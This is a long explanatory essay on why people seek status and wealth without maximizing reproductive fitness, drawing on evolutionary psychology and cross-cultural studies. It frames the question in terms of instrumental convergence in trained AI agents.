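# Why people seek power and wealth without maximizing fitness, and what this suggests about trained AI agents

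## What does it mean to say that people execute adaptations instead of maximizing fitness?

Evolutionary psychology studies the human mind as a product of natural selection. Its founders describe a person as having many inherited mechanisms, each of which helped ancestors with a particular problem, such as finding food, choosing a mate or detecting cheats. They deny that people are trying, consciously or unconsciously, to leave as many descendants as possible. Yet people in many settings work hard for status, wealth and influence, which almost any agent that can plan would find useful, whatever its goals. This raises the question of how a mind made of specialized mechanisms comes to seek things that serve so many goals. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train some AI agents by strengthening whatever behaviour led to success, and natural selection shaped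 human motives in an at least loosely similar way.

In biology, fitness is the rate at which an organism passes on its genes, including through the offspring of relatives. Strictly speaking, it belongs to a design rather than an individual. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) follows the biologist Alan Grafen in defining it as the average number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce, so an animal's death by lightning is bad luck and doesn't mean it had low fitness. An adaptation is an inherited trait that became common because it helped ancestors reproduce. Since this definition depends on a trait's past effects, Symons notes, the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it does people any good today.

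Our taste for sugar shows that why a trait evolved can differ from what the person who has it wants. When calories were scarce, people who liked sweet things ate more of the foods that kept them and their children alive, so the liking spread. But a person who reaches for a cake wants the cake, not more descendants. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, a page from an online community interested in reasoning and AI, points out that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Their tastes don't change this way, and many of them buy saccharin, which is sweet but lacks the calories that made a taste for sweetness useful.

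Contraception is harder to reconcile with the view that people maximize fitness, because it directly affects reproduction. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They can see that some couples of ordinary means have very large families, but hardly anyone copies them. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides point out that prosperous people have fewer children than many poorer families in the same societies, and that large numbers of those poorer children are perfectly healthy. This counts against the reply that people have small families so that they can take better care of each child. Tooby and Cosmides also mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that averaged more than ten children per family for years. People who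 maximized fitness would have tried to learn from the Hutterites, but other North Americans took little interest in them.

### Why selection left the goal out

The standard wording of the idea comes from Tooby and Cosmides's *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992): "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer acts on its adaptations whether or not they currently raise its fitness.

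They reason that over many generations, heritable variants that led on average to more reproduction replaced variants that led to less. This process built up a set of mechanisms, each of which responds to certain cues in certain ways. An individual inherits the genetic basis of these mechanisms at conception, and from then on the mechanisms and the surroundings together cause what the individual does. Selection cannot adjust behaviour to suit the individual's current situation, because differences in reproduction change only the designs of later generations. When behaviour does fit present circumstances, it is because the present resembles the past in the ways the mechanism depends on.

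Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as an example. Inbreeding harms offspring, so a disposition to avoid sex with siblings would have spread. People can't perceive genetic relatedness directly, so on their account the evolved mechanism dampens sexual interest in anyone with whom a person was closely associated in the first years of life. Among foragers, that cue was a reliable sign of kinship. But Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from a very early age, and those children grew up without sexual interest in one another, even though the avoidance had no particular benefit for their fitness. The mechanism and the shared upbringing already explain the behaviour, so researchers don't need to find a benefit, although they could always invent one, such as that strangers are easier to deceive and so make better mates.

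Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection did not produce a fully general device for working out what would raise fitness here and now, and doing it, because no such device could exist. Any rule for making decisions has to use cues, and a cue is informative only if it reliably goes with the same outcome. Being raised together was a sign of being siblings in one environment and of not being siblings in another. A rule that had to work in every possible environment could not rely on any cue, so it would choose at random. This argument seems sound against a perfectly general maximizer, but hardly anyone believes in one, and a mind could be far short of perfect generality and still track fitness rather well. Their second argument is stronger. Fitness is a long-run consequence that no one can observe at the moment of acting. Even a creature that learns from experience needs some present sign of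 success to learn from, and the available signs are things like sweetness, warmth and sexual pleasure, which went with reproduction in the past.

For this reason they think that people's goals are closer to "stay warm" or "protect your infant" than to "have as many offspring as possible", and that goals of the latter kind are probably impossible to build into any computational system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) did much to bring these ideas to readers interested in AI, disagrees that such goals are impossible to build. An agent that wanted only to spread its genes, and knew that this required eating, would eat without needing an appetite. Yudkowsky's explanation for why no such agent evolved is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason far ahead. Selection works by small changes, so when the ancestors of humans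 began to reason about consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all those rewards with a single abstract goal would have been a large change. The concept of natural selection is also less than two centuries old, and a brain without it could hardly have aimed at fitness in any detail.

The historical explanation is a more modest claim than the impossibility argument and is easier to believe. It also accounts for the awkward fact that biologists now understand fitness quite well and still use contraception.

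### The dispute of 1990

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the modern field to around 1990, when Tooby and Cosmides joined Symons at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 1990 the three were arguing in the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* with other Darwinians, who studied human behaviour by asking whether people who followed a custom or way of life had more children than people who did not. Napoleon Chagnon had reported that among the Yanomamo of Amazonia, men who had killed had more offspring on average than men of similar age who had not. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook had compared Tibetans in polyandrous marriages (several husbands to one wife) with Tibetans who were not, and had concluded that polyandry raised fitness in certain conditions. Robin Dunbar proposed that all the different social systems within a species might come from one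 rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied in different circumstances.

Symons thought that such results showed next to nothing about the mind. A rule like Dunbar's would resemble a chess program that consisted only of the instruction "win". The Tibetan study explained polyandry by landlords, taxes, monasteries and agricultural estates, none of which has existed long enough for selection to produce a mechanism adapted to it. If Yanomamo killers had turned out to have no more children than anyone else, Chagnon would surely not have concluded that people lack the ability to copy successful strategies, so the correlation did not test that ability. Tooby and Cosmides added that if a behaviour raises fitness at present, that fact needs a causal explanation, and the behaviour's later effects on reproduction cannot be the cause.

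The best case for the other side comes from the biologist Richard Alexander (1990), in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*. He argues that nobody observes a mental mechanism directly. Investigators infer what it is for by watching what people do and judging what the behaviour achieves. Selection, too, changed mental mechanisms only through their effects on behaviour. Alexander remarks, with some justice, that Symons's own examples all rest on prior knowledge of behaviour and its probable function. He also thinks people can come close to maximizing fitness without wanting to. They can imagine courses of action, weigh the advantages and disadvantages, and pursue things several steps removed from reproduction. Status may go with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the resources that children need. People may pursue these things while vehemently denying any interest in reproductive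 success. Alexander also argues that if other people were the part of the environment that mattered most in human evolution, then that environment has changed less since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 10,000 years ago, than talk of ancient minds in a modern world would suggest.

Tooby and Cosmides do not accept population growth as evidence that people maximize fitness. The human population grew from about five million to about five billion in ten thousand years, so people have on average reproduced very successfully. But better food production and medicine account for most of the growth, perhaps all of it, and gains that large could hide many mechanisms that no longer promote reproduction as they once did. Competition for social position cannot have contributed directly, because one person's gain in position is another's loss.

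Their reply to the argument about imagined courses of action is that a planner needs goals, and needs cues to recognize when it has reached them. Those cues come from the past. Narcotics, erotica and artificial sweeteners all supply such a cue without the consequence that used to follow it. People can make more of these things as they get better at planning and technology, so intelligence doesn't guarantee that behaviour will stay close to maximizing fitness.

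Alexander has a fair point about method, and Tooby and Cosmides concede part of it when they call studies of reproduction in living societies very useful for building models of human adaptations. The two sides are closer on what people want than the tone of the papers suggests, since Alexander describes people as pursuing status and wealth without needing to think about descendants. They disagree mainly about whether those pursuits still lead to children. Whether they ever did is an empirical question, but the small families of the modern rich are strong evidence that they don't reliably do so now.

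### Executors that learn and plan

Another objection is that the mind may not be so specialized. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, say they most oppose the view that the mind consists mostly of general-purpose, content-independent mechanisms for learning and reasoning. Their slogan that "our modern skulls house a Stone Age mind", which the philosopher David Buller quotes in a survey of the field, expresses the opposite extreme. Many positions lie between the two. People learn to read, play chess and do algebra, which no Pleistocene forager did, and this is hard to explain without some fairly general abilities.

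People can have a good deal of general ability and still be adaptation executors. The capacity to learn is itself an inherited trait that may have become common because it helped ancestors reproduce, and a person who uses it is executing an adaptation. To say that people execute adaptations is to deny that fitness is the goal of all their learning and reasoning. Without that denial, the phrase would rule nothing out, because anything a person does could count as executing an adaptation.

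An adaptation executor can do more than react by reflex. Many adaptations are conditional rules. Cleaner fish of one species typically begin life as females, and a female becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group, so the adaptation is the rule rather than either sex. Other adaptations are heuristics, meaning rules of action or judgement that work in familiar conditions without computing the best option. A rat will eat an unfamiliar food if it has smelled that food on another rat's mouth, which takes little effort and is usually safe. People also plan, which means they choose actions by using a model of the world to predict and compare the results. Tooby and Cosmides say that the capacity to plan is itself an evolved adaptation, and Symons calls the human being "an active assessor and planner".

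He also gives an example of planning that does not serve fitness. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. The anthropologist R. C. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, all for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, even though material wealth was associated with obtaining wives among Efe men. The journey takes foresight, a bargain and most of a day, and its goal is a chemical effect on brain mechanisms that evolved without it.

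### Ends, means and the puzzle

A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something wanted because it helps to get something else. The two are easy to confuse when discussing evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because eating it helped their ancestors reproduce, but a person eating cake wants the sweetness for its own sake. "Instrumental" here always refers to the agent's own reasons.

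The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to state a thesis about intelligent agents in general, with future AI systems chiefly in mind. He argued that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. His examples of such goals include staying in existence, improving one's own reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources. Money, for instance, is useful both to an agent that wants to cure a disease and to one that wants to collect stamps. The formal arguments for the thesis rest on their own assumptions.

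Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through other people, so it fits the thesis almost by definition. Status, the standing that leads others to defer to someone out of fear or respect, also fits it for a social animal.

Bostrom's thesis starts from an agent that has some final goal and reasons its way to the useful means. The people whom Tooby, Cosmides and Symons describe have many goals, and they inherited much of the machinery behind them without any reasoning of their own. Yet some of their goals overlap with the means that Bostrom's agent would pursue. Symons's sketch of human social life includes sensual pleasure, self-esteem, status and the desire to hold on to sexual partners "and other useful persons". *Thou Art Godshatter* lists social status among the things that people simply want, along with sex, song and learning. So specialized mechanisms,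 none of which aims at power in general, have produced a creature that pursues much of what the thesis predicts for such an agent, and that often seems to want it for its own sake.

People may have evolved a standing desire for status and resources because these helped their ancestors in many different situations, without each person having to work out their usefulness. Children may also learn the desire as they find that approval and money lead to other good things, or adults may reason their way to it. Most of the time, people would behave the same way in all three cases. The difference appears when status no longer brings other benefits. Someone who wanted it only as a means should then lose interest, while someone who wants it for itself, as people want sugar, will keep seeking it.

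## Do people everywhere seek status and wealth, and did it bring them more children?

Psychologists disagree about whether the desire for status is part of human nature. In 1943, Abraham Maslow described an innate desire for reputation and prestige, but several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out, and some findings suggest that wanting it is a sign of poor psychological adjustment. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed evidence from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics, public health and the study of organizations, and concluded that the desire is fundamental.

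Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their own goals. Other writers call this prestige. Anderson and colleagues exclude dominance, which works through fear, and treat power and wealth as separate things that sometimes bring status. For instance, a supervisor who got the job through a relative may have power over people who don't respect him. So their conclusion is about a narrower desire than the desire for power in general.

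### Is the desire for status a basic one?

Anderson and colleagues took four criteria from earlier theories of motivation. Having or lacking the thing desired must affect people's long-term well-being and health, not only their mood. The motive must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings, and also guide attention and emotion. It must not derive from another motive, the way a desire for ice cream derives from hunger. Finally, it must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although its strength may vary.

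In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Business students became happier if they gained status when they moved from their course to a job, and less happy if they lost it. Income predicts happiness only weakly, but studies in England, Denmark and the United States found that people who earn more than their neighbours tend to be more satisfied. Unemployment also lowers well-being more when the people nearby have work.

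Other studies asked people to mark their standing in their community on a drawing of a ten-rung ladder. Those who chose lower rungs had more depression and anxiety and more signs of risk for heart disease, even when researchers allowed for income, education, and habits such as smoking. S. Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and followed them in quarantine for five days, and those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop a respiratory infection.

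These results show that low status is bad for people, but not that people want higher status. People can be harmed by lacking something they don't crave, such as vitamin D. Causation may also run the other way, since cheerful and healthy people may find it easier to win respect. Experiments help test whether status affects well-being. Leary, Cottrell and Phillips gave people false reports of how many members of their group had picked them as leader, and the reports changed their self-esteem even after allowing for how accepted they felt.

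The evidence about behaviour bears more directly on whether people want status. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people watch for signs of rank, try to look valuable to others, prefer groups where they will rank higher, and react strongly when their standing is at risk. Some of this evidence is anecdotal, such as Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif's description of a company whose vice-presidents all started with a one-pen desk set. One of them moved to a two-pen set, and within four days all of them had worked their way up to three pens.

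Some theorists think that people seek status only in order to be liked, so Anderson and colleagues focused particularly on the need to belong. Among 1,377 students at two high schools, those who felt more respected at school had higher self-esteem, even after controlling for how well liked they felt. Several other studies show the same pattern. This rules out that explanation, but people could also want status for the influence, help and scarce goods it brings, and controlling for belonging doesn't rule that out. The evidence that people want status for its own sake is therefore weaker than the evidence that they care about it.

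The broadest evidence on culture comes from a survey by Tay and Diener of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt respected reported greater well-being, and respect predicted their long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need did. But the questions about respect covered only whether people felt that others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and someone can want decent treatment without wanting to rank above anyone. *Striving for superiority* describes a laboratory experiment on this point, in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. This is a single experiment with a far narrower range than the survey.

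### Where status ranks among other motives

*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 15,915 people in 42 countries about what mattered to them. The first round ran from 2016 to 2019 in 32 countries and the second from April to November 2020 in 29, with 19 countries in both. Participants rated their agreement with 66 statements, six for each of eleven motives, on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement about status was "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position." The table gives the average scores over all countries.

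| Motive | 2016–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a partner | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 5.70 |
| Caring for one's children | 5.37 | 5.76 |
| Getting along in groups | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Protecting oneself from dangerous people | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| Worry about exclusion by friends | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| Independence from friends | 4.32 | 4.40 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 4.61 |
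| Worry about a breakup | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| Finding a partner | 3.41 | 3.23 |

Status ranked fifth before the pandemic and seventh in 2020, when people worried more about disease and danger, though its own average hardly changed. On this evidence, people care about status, but clearly less than about their partners, relatives and children. The exact order means little, because some statements are easier to agree with than others. Nearly everyone in a couple will say that a partner's loyalty is important, but one of the statements about finding a partner is about spending a lot of time thinking about how to meet one, and people who already had partners answered it too.

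In the first round, the average status score was above the midpoint of the scale in 29 of the 32 countries. Senegal had the highest score, at 5.81, and Spain the lowest, at 3.76. By 2020 Spain's average had risen to 4.26, and the American average had fallen from 4.37 to 3.70, the lowest of that round. Different people took part in each round, so some of these shifts probably come from who happened to answer. Pick and colleagues recruited university students, community volunteers and paid online workers, whose average age was 24 in the first round and 29 in the second. The survey is therefore weak evidence about older people, and weaker still about foragers or subsistence farmers. It also had no questions about wanting wealth.

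Answers to such questions probably understate the desire, because people have a reason to hide it. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, note that the Navajo and the Zuni kept people who seemed to strongly want status out of positions of authority, considering such people less trustworthy than others. The paper's first two studies tested whether something similar happens at work by having employed people rate several coworkers. The more a coworker seemed to want status, the less the raters respected and admired them, although the relation was weak (standardized coefficients of −0.12 and −0.14).

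The experiments that followed had larger effects. Choi and Anderson asked 606 people to imagine a hard-working, pleasant colleague called Kevin or Katherine. Some participants read that a desire for status drove the colleague's behaviour, others read that a desire for achievement did, and the rest read nothing about motives. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the status-seeker's status at 4.79 on average, compared with 5.91 for the achiever and 5.87 for the colleague with no stated motive. The description of the status-seeker was unflattering, since it mentioned that the colleague was much more likely to work late for the team if others would notice. In a later study, participants saw only a chart of Kevin's personality test. They rated his status at 4.53 when the chart put his desire for status above that of 96 per cent of people, and at 5.31 when the chart put it above that of only 4 per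 cent.

The main reason seems to be that people see a desire for status as a sign of selfishness. When the chart also showed that Kevin was strongly team-oriented, the penalty shrank from 1.11 points to 0.42. In another study, a Kevin who wanted status in order to help his team still scored lower than a Kevin whose motives weren't mentioned. An earlier study found the opposite, that people gain standing when they seem to want it, but it measured the desire for respect and the desire for approval together.

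Choi and Anderson also cite work by Kim and Pettit, who found that people disapprove of the desire for status and try to hide their own, so an average of 4.6 in a questionnaire may be too low. Countries may also differ in how much people disapprove of open ambition, so part of the gap between Senegal and Spain could be a difference in candour. However, people have less to lose by admitting ambition to a researcher than to a coworker, and nobody has measured how much they hold back in such surveys. Behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, but the motive behind it can be unclear, because someone may work late either to achieve things or to be admired.

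### Status and children in nonindustrial societies

The desire for status may be so common because selection produced it directly. That could have happened if people who gained status left more surviving children than people who did not. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 statistical results from 46 studies of men. It used nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. The studies measured status by physical formidability (such as height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting skill, material wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success by the number of surviving children, total births, deaths among children, success in finding wives and lovers, or "wife quality", which includes a wife's age and how much food she produces.

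The overall correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Higher-status men did have more reproductive success, but status accounted for less than 4 per cent of the differences between men. In other male primates, the correlation between dominance rank and mating success was 0.80. The human correlation for mating success alone was much lower, at about 0.20 in societies that allow polygyny (one man with several wives) and 0.13 in monogamous ones. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that status benefits human males less because people depend on one another for food, they form coalitions against bullies, men guard their mates, and women have more choice.

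Men's status was more strongly correlated with their number of surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, where men could have several wives (about 0.30) than where they could not (about 0.19). In monogamous societies but not polygynous ones, high-status men married women who were healthier, more productive or quicker to have another child. Their children were less likely to die young only in polygynous societies. Overall, status was more strongly associated with mating and births than with children's survival. The authors infer that the traits behind status evolved more through finding mates than through caring for offspring, though they add that fathers could not control much of what killed children.

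The correlation between status and reproductive success depended little on how people got their food. It was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who garden with simple tools and 0.18 among plough farmers. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure comes from only 15 results and the difference was not significant. This is surprising because many foraging groups are fairly egalitarian. Adults, or at least adult men, decide things by consensus, people can leave a group that has a bully in it, and a leader gains little or nothing materially. After people began to farm about 10,000 years ago, some could own herds and land, so one might expect status to have increased reproductive success much more. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports a similar result for 90 human populations: how unequally children are distributed among people hardly depends on how a population gets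 its food. It suggests that monogamy norms, which are very common in farming and market societies, limit this inequality where wealth would otherwise increase it.

Status also had about the same relation with reproduction whether a study measured it by strength, hunting, wealth or influence. This fits an old proposal by the anthropologist William Irons that in most societies people count as successful when they achieve the things that make reproduction likely. If he is right, a man who pursued whatever his neighbours admired would usually have had more children as a result, even if he didn't know why they admired it.

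These averages cover a lot of variation. Unlike the Yanomamo killers Chagnon studied, warriors among the Waorani of Ecuador, who also garden and had similar politics, did not have more surviving children than other men. In the nineteenth century, landowners in a rural Swedish parish had more surviving children than people without land, while in rural Finland differences in wealth were small and had little effect on selection. The meta-analysis also tested for a straight-line relation, so it could miss what happened at the very top of society. Sultans and emperors controlled access to large numbers of women, and some common lineages of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, trace back to rulers such as Genghis Khan.

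Research on the Tsimane, who fish, hunt and grow plantains, rice and manioc in the Bolivian Amazon, shows how status might bring men more children. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 16,000 Tsimane lived in more than 90 villages of 50 to 500 people in 2015, with little access to modern medicine. Their population was growing by over 3.5 per cent a year. Von Rueden, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan studied dominance and prestige among Tsimane men and found that high-status men had more affairs than other men, but also had more children within their marriages, and fewer of those children died. According to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*, the researchers concluded that status worked mainly by letting a man marry a younger wife and by helping him recruit allies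 for disputes and for producing food.

Dominance and prestige are hard to separate in such studies. A physically large man can hurt people, but he is also a useful ally, so his size may bring him both fear and respect. Men's goals also change with age. In another study, Tsimane men had fewer affairs as they gained dependents. Von Rueden and Jaeggi think that status may become a kind of insurance for older men, because in many societies a man's allies help him through illness, conflict and food shortages. Even among the Tsimane, villages differ in how unequal they are and in whether influential men have more children, depending on how far they are from the market town.

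This evidence shows that men with status tended to have more children, but not that wanting status was what helped them. Height, strength and hunting skill tend to confer status but are not status themselves, and a strong, healthy man might have a large family without caring what anyone thought of him. Having many children could also raise a man's status, since his children and in-laws are potential allies. Symons objected to earlier work of this kind that a present correlation between a behaviour and fitness doesn't reveal what the mind evolved to do, and his objection applies here too. Living foragers are also an imperfect guide to ancient ones. Von Rueden and Jaeggi think status may once have brought men more children than it does now, because foragers today often live on poor land and may be more egalitarian for that reason.

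Choi and Anderson's experiments suggest, however, that people give less status to those who openly want it. If so, the desire would have benefited only people who could hide it or who also gave others real help. A strong, open desire for status might have been less useful than a moderate one.

### What is known about women

The meta-analysis covers men only. In a commentary on it, *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, Smith (2016) writes that people try to gain or keep status in human groups everywhere, and that this is particularly evident among men. Some evolutionary theorists expect this difference, because an extra mate can increase a man's number of children more than a woman's. They think men compete for position across a whole community, while women care more about having a strong network of individual supporters. But von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that women in nonindustrial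 societies often have important roles in making decisions and settling conflicts, especially where people inherit through the mother's line.

Redhead and Power (2022), in *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, argue that the visible difference may be weak evidence of what women want or can do. In most societies men hold the more visible public positions, but norms about what is proper for each sex limit women's access to them. If people use sex as a convenient marker of who should lead, the result can match what sexual selection would predict, although the cause is different. Choi and Anderson's second study provides some evidence of such norms, since the penalty for seeming to want status was larger for female coworkers than for male ones. Their experiment with Kevin and Katherine, however, found no such difference.

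Women have this desire too, whatever its origin. Anderson and colleagues found that status matters to both sexes, and women outnumbered men in both rounds of the 42-country survey, so its averages reflect women's answers more than men's. A desire that evolved because it won mates for men could appear in women because both sexes inherit most of the same genes. It could also have helped women in other ways, such as by bringing food and support for their children, or women may learn it, as men may. Nobody has pooled studies of women's status and reproduction as von Rueden and Jaeggi did for men, so there is no good way to choose between these explanations yet.

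### The payoff in industrial societies

The link between status and children is different in rich countries, where contraception weakens the connection between sex and births. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that, for this reason, researchers who study male traits in industrial populations often count sexual partners instead of offspring. They assume that more partners would have led to more children in ancestral conditions. Today, a man whose wealth or fame brings him many partners might have no more children than his neighbour.

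Several studies of modern societies, including some in the United States and Europe, find that richer men still have slightly more children on average. According to von Rueden and Jaeggi, this is largely because poorer men are more likely to be childless. *A matter of time*, a study using registers of Finland's whole population, likewise starts from the view that status affects people's chances of finding a partner and having children.

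Rich men as a group still have slightly more children than poor men because fewer of them are childless, even though rich fathers can have small families. This is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's remark that prosperous people have fewer children than many poorer families do, because they were comparing families, which leaves out men who never had one. In industrial societies, the number of children no longer rises steadily with wealth. Wealth still gives men some reproductive advantage, but mostly by keeping them from being among the poorest.

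Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention another reason why wealth might not bring larger families. Where a child's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, parents who invest in status have a motive to have fewer children, so the pursuit of status reduces family size. Those at the very top may be the only ones who don't have to choose between status and more children.

### Does the pursuit outlast its payoff?

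If the desire for status became common because status brought more children, and people still want it where it brings few or none, they are executing an adaptation. A fitness maximizer would stop pursuing promotions once they no longer led to more children, and would put the time and money into a larger family instead. The survey by Pick and colleagues gives some support for the idea that people are executing an adaptation, since respondents cared about status both in countries with easy access to contraception and in countries without it. How much they care about status need not depend on how many children it brings, and there is little sign that it does, although nobody has compared the two country by country.

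Yet the persistence of status seeking is weaker evidence for an inherited desire than it seems, because status still brings many benefits besides children. Anderson and colleagues themselves give a non-evolutionary reason to expect people to want status. Rank differences appear in every human group, and people of higher rank get attention, privileges, influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce goods. People could therefore learn to want status, or work out that it would help them. Even without an inherited liking for status, they might have kept seeking it after it began to bring fewer extra children.

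So the modern evidence counts strongly against the idea that people seek status in order to have children. It doesn't show whether they inherit the desire for status, learn it or reason their way to it. In egalitarian foraging groups, leaders get little or no material benefit from their rank, yet men still compete for standing as hunters. But the best hunters attract more allies and sharing partners, and wives who are more fertile and productive, so even this case doesn't show that people want status when it brings them no present rewards.

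### Selection as a confound

Humans have many unrelated goals, and large numbers of them pursue status and wealth, as Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence would predict. But this is a clean test of the thesis only if people pursue status and wealth because these help them achieve their other goals. If men who won status fathered more children for thousands of generations, selection could have built in the desire for status directly, like the taste for sugar. People's desire for status would then not be evidence about agents without the same history.

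Even a correlation of 0.19 between status and reproductive success would have been enough for selection to strengthen the desire for status, provided that the link was fairly steady and the desire was heritable, because small advantages add up over many generations. The standard equation for the response to selection multiplies the heritability of a trait by the strength of selection on it. Suppose that desire for status correlates at 0.3 with gaining it and affects the number of children only in that way. Its correlation with reproductive success would then be 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06. Suppose also that the standard deviation in men's number of children is 0.7 of the average, that the desire has a heritability of 0.3, and that it increases reproductive success only in men. The average desire would then rise by about 0.006 standard deviations per generation, or by one full standard deviation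 in roughly 170 generations, which is less than five thousand years. Apart from the 0.19, these inputs are guesses, and the calculation ignores the disadvantages of wanting status, which must have stopped the rise at some point.

Other primates provide further evidence for direct selection. Their males compete for rank, which increases their mating success far more than status increases men's. Few people would suppose that monkeys compete because they have worked out the benefits of rank. If human ancestors wanted rank before they could plan far ahead, planning can't be the original source of that desire.

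Much of what people strive for, however, is learned. Redhead and Power describe societies in which status depends on hunting, oratory or cattle, and they argue that some of these standards are arbitrary conventions, such as which art a culture admires. No gene could specify a desire for a particular status symbol, such as a three-pen desk set. If natural selection gave people any innate desire here, it was probably a broad one, such as wanting the respect of those around them, and they learned the rest. Such a broad desire would have been useful in many situations, which makes it harder to distinguish from a desire that people acquire because it is useful.

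Even if selection built in the desire for status, usefulness explains it in one sense, because the desire spread by bringing ancestors mates, allies and sometimes help in hard times. But these benefits all served a single end, which was leaving more descendants than others in the same group. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's results suggest that for men, status did this more by increasing births than by helping their children survive. The human case is therefore reasonable evidence that competition for mates and allies can produce a lasting desire for status. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would develop the same desire just because status was useful for its other goals.

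## Is the wish for status an inherited drive, a learned preference or a plan?

Selection could have strengthened the desire for status over many generations, but it isn't clear what people inherited. They might inherit mechanisms that deal specifically with rank, or something much simpler, such as pleasure at being liked, and learn the rest. They might also inherit no special interest in other people's opinions and come to want status entirely through learning or planning. Most people who defend one of these explanations accept that the others play some part, so they disagree mainly about where the desire starts.

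### Inherited mechanisms for dominance and prestige

Researchers who think people have specific adaptations for rank usually explain dominance and prestige separately. In *Social status part 2/2*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivations with future AI in mind, quotes examples of each from the blogger Scott Alexander. An employee who hates her boss and obeys only because the boss could fire her is responding to dominance. Fans who want to meet a rock star are responding to prestige, since he can't hurt them and they may need nothing from him.

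The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained prestige as a result of people learning from each other. A novice hunter gains by staying close to a skilled one and watching him, and gives him deference and favours in return. People could therefore have evolved both a tendency to respect skilled people and a desire to be respected for their own skill. Dominance can be explained without such learning, because many animals give way to stronger rivals they learn nothing from.

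Anyone who wants status also has to know what will bring it. *Status-impact assessment* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2023) proposes that people have an adaptation for this, which stores estimates of how much each act, trait or event would raise or lower a person's standing. Some of the estimates may be partly inborn, because helping one's group probably raised status throughout human evolution and being lazy or selfish probably lowered it. People then adjust their estimates to local conditions, since one group may value hunters most and another warriors. They also fit new things into old categories, treating computer coding as a useful skill and a nice car as a valuable resource. Emotions such as pride and shame draw on the estimates and push people towards what raises their standing.

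Durkee and colleagues asked 815 people in India and 822 in the United States to each rate how much forty acts, traits and events would change their status among people their own age. The items included being a good dancer and failing to perform a group task. Participants' ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of other participants, with an estimated correlation of 0.96 in the United States and 0.82 in India. People who wanted status more were slightly better at judging which things mattered most, but the direction of this link is unclear. Wanting status may make people pay attention to what brings it, or people who understand what brings status may succeed more often and come to want more. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they wanted status in either country.

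Such close agreement is weak evidence for an inherited system, because Americans also agree about things they have learned, such as which cars are expensive. Durkee and colleagues cite other research that found strong agreement across cultures. That is better evidence, but any group has good reason to respect members who help it, so people in many places could learn similar standards. The study shows that people know what brings status, but it shows much less about how they came to know it or why they care.

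### Simple rewards that learning extends

Byrnes agrees that people inherit something, but thinks an innate drive to lead, or to imitate successful people, is the wrong kind of thing for genes to specify. In *Social status part 2/2*, he describes status in terms of leading, where the leader is the person whose preferences mostly decide what happens in an interaction. Everyone has a practical reason to want to lead, because the leader gets to choose the food, the topic of conversation and much else.

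Byrnes compares the desire to lead with the desire to keep back from a cliff edge. People keep back partly because they know a fall would hurt, and partly because they inherited a fear of heights. The two causes usually lead to the same behaviour, but not always. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they understand the danger, while many refuse to touch large spiders they know are harmless. Byrnes thinks people also want to lead for both kinds of reason, but that the inherited part consists of two simpler drives, one to feel liked or admired and one to feel feared. Satisfying either drive tends to help a person get their way.

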